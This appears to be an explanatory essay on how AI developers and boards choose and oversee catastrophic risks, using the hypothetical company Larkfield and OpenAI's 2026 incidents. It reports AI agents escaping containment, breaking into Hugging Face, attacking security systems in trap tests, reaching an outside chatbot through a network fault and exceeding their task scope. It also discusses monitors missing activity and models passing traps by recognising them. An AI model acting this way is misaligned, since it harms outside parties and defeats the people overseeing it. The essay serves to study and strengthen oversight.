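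The communications director's best argument is that all four of Larkfield's product lines depend on trust. Banks, ministries and parents can't inspect the model to work out what a product will do next month, so they rely on what they have heard about Larkfield. If the chatbot harms a teenager, the ministry may cancel its contract even though the system it uses works perfectly.

A company can also lose trust when it has done nothing wrong. Ortutay reports Anthropic's warning that a serious safety incident at any leading developer could affect Anthropic, even if its own models caused no harm. Nolan adds that the filing treats Amodei's personal reputation as a risk. An approach that starts from the company's own failures would miss both risks.

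The head of safety replies that someone responsible for reputation will sometimes protect it by hiding things. Suppose disclosing a near miss would cost Larkfield $50 million in sales, while hiding it would cost $200 million if a journalist found out. A manager who cares only about reputation should then hide it whenever the chance of discovery is below 25%. That manager would be ignoring the next victim, who might have been saved if other people had known about the fault.

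Real companies feel this pressure. Mowshowitz recounts that Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents in its hacking tests were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later walked the letter back. Amodei has accepted that the company could have handled it better. Fortune (2026) reported that after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions at a round table because the company was still investigating. That may have been ordinary caution. Within days, Hugging Face had published a 23-page account with contributions from OpenAI, which promised to publish more of its own side later (Fortune, 2026).

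Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts is a good example of the opposite approach, because a company concerned only with its image would have stopped after finding three incidents. Staff found the fourth while preparing material for an outside evaluator.

Kierans and colleagues cite research on the Japanese nuclear industry to show where a habit of hiding bad news can lead. The research found that before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, the industry formally complied with the rules but engaged in "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Kierans and colleagues also cite interviews with judges, lawyers and insurers suggesting that thorough records of how an operator manages its risks can reduce its liability and help it get insurance. Being open about risks may therefore harm an operator less than its managers expect.

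The head of safety has the better argument, because a company that prevents harm and admits its mistakes will protect most of its reputation, while one that manages reputation directly may neglect the harm. Larkfield keeps reputational harm off the ranking and includes lost customers in the cost of each event. The board still agrees to monitor trust, using two measures that would get worse if Larkfield hid an incident: the number of incidents that outsiders discovered first, and the number of days Larkfield took to tell the people affected. The communications director can advise on the wording of a disclosure but has no vote on whether to make one.

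The finance department keeps a separate register for cases where trust falls although Larkfield's model did not fail, such as after an incident at a competitor.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

A government order can also force a developer to withdraw its products, even without misuse, loss of control or a scandal. On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took the models offline for everyone, presumably because it couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign. The company sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend to argue against the order. It restored the models on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

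This was a shared-model failure with no technical fault. It affected customers whether they used the models to write poetry or to test a bank's security.

Some of the damage may outlast such an order. Fortune reports that the Pentagon, already in dispute with Anthropic, said that month that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off the company's models and would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider". Other customers could also decide to stop relying on a single provider, even if they have no dispute with the developer.

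Anthropic still had older models to sell, but Larkfield would not. If Larkfield earned $5 billion a year, 19 days without sales would cost about $0.26 billion. At a 5% yearly chance, the expected loss would be $13 million a year, less than a tenth of the figure for a chatbot scandal. If a permanent order wiped out the company's $100 billion value, a yearly chance of just 1 in 500 would give it the same expected loss as loss of control.

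Whether government action is a risk in its own right depends on what prompted it. If a regulator withdraws Larkfield's model after a terrorist has used it, the order is a consequence of misuse, and is already treated that way in Larkfield's list. But the June order came during Anthropic's long quarrel with the government over military uses of Claude. By Fortune's count, it was the second time that year the federal government had blacklisted the company. A developer could receive an order like that even if it prevented every harm on Larkfield's list.

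Such orders may also become more routine. The Lawfare analysis describes the administration's arrangements as a licensing system in practice and notes that OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

So an order that follows from a political dispute or a change in policy should have its own entry. That entry belongs in the finance register because the order mainly threatens the company. People outside the company may even be better off without the model.

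Another reason to keep political risk off the main ranking is that reducing it can make other risks worse. Anthropic could probably have reduced its political risk by dropping its limits on surveillance and weapons. If Larkfield similarly let a government customer do as it liked, unlawful seizure of power would become more likely. A board that ranked both risks on one list, measured in dollars, might protect its revenue by increasing the danger to the public.

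The board asks the finance director to negotiate a licence for another developer's model, which Larkfield could offer to customers if it had to withdraw its own.

### Larkfield's order

The directors put loss of control first. The Hugging Face incident shows that it can harm strangers, METR's reasoning suggests that the risk will grow as models improve, and an uncontrolled model could disable the defences against the other risks. Larkfield is also unusually exposed for a company of its size, because its model already works inside its training systems.

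Misuse for weapons or cyberattacks comes second. One director votes to put it first, because the head of safety's probability estimate could as easily be too low as too high, and because a pathogen can't be recalled. The others agree about the pathogen, but they give more weight to the fact that a terrorist could try many other suppliers, whereas only Larkfield can control its own model.

Harm to vulnerable chatbot users ranks third, although the finance director's table could be used to justify dropping it. The board has already seen records of near misses, so it can't claim it wasn't warned, and Larkfield's money would reduce this risk more than any other. The risks of manipulation, theft and the seizure of power stay with the employees who are working out how to measure them.

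## Putting the chosen risk before the board and revising the choice

Larkfield's board has ranked its three critical risks. Each risk still needs an owner, a board committee to watch it, regular figures, a way for staff to raise warnings without going through the product teams, and someone who can delay a release.

The directors first consider making the chief technology officer responsible for loss of control, since the model already works inside the training systems that officer runs. But the officer's bonus depends on finishing the next model on time, so they choose the head of safety, who is already responsible for harm to chatbot users. They make the head of security responsible for misuse. Either of them can delay a release for 14 days without anyone's permission, because someone who had to persuade the sales team first would probably fail in launch week. Only the committee can shorten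 or extend the delay.

The committee has three members, none of whom works for Larkfield. Its one-page remit lists the risks it watches, the reports it receives and when, and its right to hire outside experts at the company's expense. The full board can overrule it only by a vote, with the reasons recorded in the minutes. Any employee can write directly to the committee's chair, who also sees the whole log of odd behaviour, not just a manager's summary.

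### Indicators for misuse and loss of control

A statement like "safeguards remain robust" gives directors nothing specific to question. Larkfield's committee instead asks for six numbers every quarter and decides in advance what staff must do when one of them gets worse.

| Risk | Indicator | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Share of disguised requests for weapons or hacking help that the model refuses in tests | Hold the release if the new model does worse than the current one |
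| Misuse | Hours when a misuse filter was off or broken | Tell the committee within a day |
| Misuse | Days between a banned user's first suspicious request and the ban | Review the filters if the typical gap exceeds a week |
| Loss of control | Share of sessions with access to tools that monitoring covers | Stop any unmonitored session in the training systems |
| Loss of control | Share of trap tests in which the model tries to get round a restriction | Hold the release if the share rises |
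| Loss of control | Time from an alert to a decision, and from the decision to a shutdown | Pause the work if nobody can explain the alert within 30 minutes |

OpenAI, for example, reported that Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, but attackers can try again. If each attempt independently had a 91.5% chance of failing, someone who made twenty attempts would get through at least once about 83% of the time. The committee therefore also needs to know how quickly staff notice a user who keeps trying.

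For loss of control, OpenAI built trap tests from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, while Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but a model that misbehaved 3% of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of getting through 100 such tests without misbehaving. A model might also behave well because it recognises the trap.

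Directors can easily misread a count of incidents. Suppose Larkfield monitors half of its agent's sessions and finds 10 incidents, then monitors all of them the next quarter and finds 16. If the number of sessions hasn't changed, the rate of incidents per monitored session has fallen by a fifth, although the count has gone up. A committee that saw only the count might punish the staff who improved the monitoring.

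Response times can show where a safeguard is slow. Larkfield copies a 30-minute rule that OpenAI adopted in August 2026. Under that rule, described in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff are expected to pause the work if an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary and they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

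An incident a month later shows how hard that is. On 20 September, an agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot by exploiting a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses. Monitoring caught it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the work, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese-language report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, they missed the limit by about two hours.

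OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system is useful, but in September most of the delay came before anyone had decided to intervene. A board that received only the 35-second figure would be reassured without learning about the longer delay before the decision.

### Who decides at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

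Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, management approves or rejects the recommendations, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees management's decisions. The committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. In September 2024, OpenAI said the committee, then chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved.

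Larkfield has formally set up something close to this. Its likely weakness is that the committee gets much of its information from the managers whose decisions it reviews.

Anthropic relies more on who chooses the directors, because its Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of them. The board and the trust must also approve any risk report whose case for going ahead depends heavily on what competitors are doing. The executives who wrote the report presumably judge when that condition applies.

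The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also let staff anonymously report possible breaches to the officer in charge of the policy, or to a director if the report concerned that officer. Larkfield's board copies this exception because the head of safety owns two of Larkfield's three critical risks and could be the subject of a complaint.

Google DeepMind has no independent public board of its own. It is part of Google, and the board of Google's parent company, Alphabet, also oversees advertising, cloud computing and self-driving cars. Alphabet's audit and compliance committee oversees risk in general, along with accounting and privacy. In 2024 the investment firm Trillium proposed adding AI to that committee's charter, but stockholders voted it down. Alphabet's founders hold most of the votes, so outside investors can propose such changes but can't pass them without the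 founders' support.

Alphabet can delay a model more easily than a company that depends on model sales. But its directors have many more things to discuss, and a failure that would bankrupt Larkfield might mean only one bad quarter for Alphabet. Of the three arrangements, Google DeepMind's gives outsiders the least evidence that a particular group of directors watches AI safety.

### Should the law require a safety committee?

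Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, propose amending corporate law to require every AI startup to have a board-level safety committee. They studied OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which each built an unusual structure to reconcile a public purpose with taking investors' money. They ask whether such companies neglect ordinary governance as a result, and conclude that this requirement would address the problems that led to these conflict-laden structures.

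The main example is Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI in 2023. Within three days, nearly 670 of the company's 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned.

A required committee would at least prevent a repeat of the situation at Blue Bell, where no group of directors was responsible for food safety. A company under commercial pressure would also find it harder to abolish its committee. For a small developer like Larkfield, a legal duty might settle an argument with investors who see the committee as a luxury.

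There are reasons to doubt that it would achieve much more. A law can require a committee, but staff and investors can still force out its members, as they did with most of OpenAI's directors in 2023. Clovis had two such committees, but its directors allegedly ignored the warnings. OpenAI already had a safety committee when its models broke into Hugging Face.

A rule limited to startups would also not cover Google and Meta. A committee that met regularly but learned little might protect directors more than the public, because its minutes would help show that the board had tried to oversee the risk.

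The proposal would be stronger if the law also required the powers and resources that make a committee useful, such as direct access to staff, a budget for outside experts and the power to delay a release. Even then, legislators would struggle to write a rule that made directors ask good questions.

### What should reopen the list

Larkfield's committee reviews its choice of risks every year, but a model can change a great deal in twelve months. Four kinds of event therefore trigger an earlier review:

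- **A model crosses a threshold, or staff can't rule out that it has.** Waiting for certainty could take weeks, during which people would go on using the model.
- **An incident or near miss occurs, including at another company.** The Hugging Face break-in was a reason for every developer that runs hacking tests to look at its own.
- **The company adds a product, a kind of customer or a new form of access.** Image editing, for example, would make sexualised images a candidate risk.
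- **A law changes.** A new duty can turn a business risk into a compliance risk.

Larkfield makes it easier to add a risk than to remove one, to discourage people from removing risks for convenience. Any committee member can add a risk until the next meeting. Removing one requires a written explanation, and nobody can do it in the 60 days before a major release.

### OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI faced two of these triggers within a few weeks. In July its models broke into Hugging Face, and on 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a different model.

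Some experts thought the company had reached that level earlier. Fortune (2026) reported on 25 July that the escaped models might already have crossed the line at which OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development. One definition of "Critical" is that a model can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. The break-in doesn't settle whether the escaped models met this definition, because people can disagree about what counts as well defended. OpenAI rates its own models and the framework is voluntary, so nobody else could make it declare that the line had been crossed.

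After the August finding, OpenAI restricted Astra's access to networks and tools and paused work on it that didn't meet the new security rules, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company was promising to contain a more capable model with the kind of safeguard that had just failed. Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* that OpenAI's test agents had escaped at least three times in the previous three weeks.

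The delays then continued:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| By 18 August | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run under new safety and security rules |
| 1 September | Confirmed Astra's "Critical" rating |
| 20 September to 1 October | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after the agent reached the outside chatbot |
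| Late September | Decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 18 November | Published an account of its safeguards from training to release |

CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company's explanation that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the new agent had not stayed within the scope of its tasks. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model yet, partly because it was much better at staying within its authorised scope. A good result for one version is therefore weak evidence about the next, and a board should ask for the tests to be repeated for each version.

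These pauses are the best public evidence that somebody at OpenAI can delay profitable work, but they don't show who. OpenAI published three posts about Astra between 7 August and 1 September, and none of them mentions the board or its safety committee. The directors may have ordered the pauses, approved them or heard about them afterwards.

In August, OpenAI also promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, a change that Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described as a rewrite. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by early December. In late September, it said it was working on a framework to codify its new guidelines for training runs.

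The November document, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, divides a model's lifecycle into research, internal use and public release. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Once employees use a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and source code, so the company has to rely more on the model's own behaviour. Applying the framework before release is a sensible change for a developer worried about loss of control, since a framework that applied only at release would have missed the Hugging Face break-in.

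The document explains how OpenAI protects against risks, but it doesn't replace the framework's list of risks to track. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the most recent proposal, doesn't replace the list either. It describes a plan for all leading developers to prove their safeguards at successive thresholds, starting with how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI did not specify the first threshold or the standard for passing it.

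More than three months after announcing the rewrite, OpenAI had considerably changed its practice but not its published list. That is better than publishing a new list without changing practice. Until the company publishes the new version, though, outsiders can't tell whether loss of control will get its own threshold.

### The dispute over the preparedness team

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed catastrophic risks. According to the summary of the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate owners for biological and cyber risks, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. Constantin objected that no single team now had a complete view of the risks.

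An OpenAI spokesperson said "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

The two sides largely agree about who does the work but disagree about whether those people still form a team. Splitting the work by subject gives each risk a clear owner and suits the different skills that a biologist and a security engineer need. But it can leave gaps between subjects. The Hugging Face break-in fell into one because it was both a cyberattack and a loss of control.

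The new arrangement may work as well as the old one if Jain sees all the results, can delay a release and can go directly to the board committee, but neither account establishes that these conditions hold. The three leaders the spokesperson listed correspond one-to-one with the three tracked categories, so it is unclear who is responsible for a model that acts against instructions in some other way.

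### How the process fails

A company can name a risk and still not monitor it. OpenAI had tracked cyberattacks since 2023, but before the break-in it concentrated its monitoring on the activities it considered most dangerous. It later acknowledged that this monitoring had not covered all training runs and other uses of models with tools. A missing coverage figure is a warning sign, because a company that can't say what share of its models' activity it monitors probably doesn't know what it has overlooked.

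Changing the list just before a release is another warning sign, though the timing may be innocent. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework on 15 April 2025 and released its o3 model the next day. It had rated its earlier models "medium" for persuasion, which the old rules allowed, so o3 might have passed anyway. Without the category, OpenAI didn't have to publish a rating that would have shown whether o3 would have passed.

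Reports that contain only good news are harder to detect from outside. The clearest sign is that journalists, customers or victims keep discovering problems before the company announces them. Larkfield's committee can test its own reports by asking an outside firm to stage an escape without warning the monitoring staff. If the next quarterly report doesn't mention the escape, either the monitoring or the reporting has failed.

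Outside assessors can also help if they hear from people managers would not have chosen. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced in November that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its work from inside. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains that the assessors have narrow assignments and no access to staff messages, and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that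 they can ask to speak to other staff.

The criticism is fair, because an employee with bad news about a manager is unlikely to want the company involved first. OpenAI lets any employee nominate an incident for publication, according to 日本時事新聞. But the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements, so the decision stays with company leaders.

Finally, a company may write one document for regulators and use another to make decisions. An outsider can check for this by looking in the latest release report for a risk named in the regulators' version. At OpenAI, manipulation is missing from the release report because the company lists it only for regulators.

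### A checklist for outsiders

Someone judging a developer from public documents should give the most weight to past delays, since they cost money and are hard to fake. Larkfield would do well on most of these questions, but it has never held back a model, so its arrangements are still unproven.

- Has the company explained why it chose these risks and rejected the most serious alternatives?
- Does one named person own each risk, and is that person's pay independent of launch dates?
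- Which directors oversee it, and can they hire their own experts?
- Does the company publish figures that could get worse, and have any of them done so?
- Can employees and outside assessors reach the directors without going through management?
- Has the company ever delayed a release or stopped training because of the risk, and who made the decision?
- When did the list last change, and how soon afterwards did the company release a model?
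- Do the risks in the regulators' document also appear in the tests before each release?
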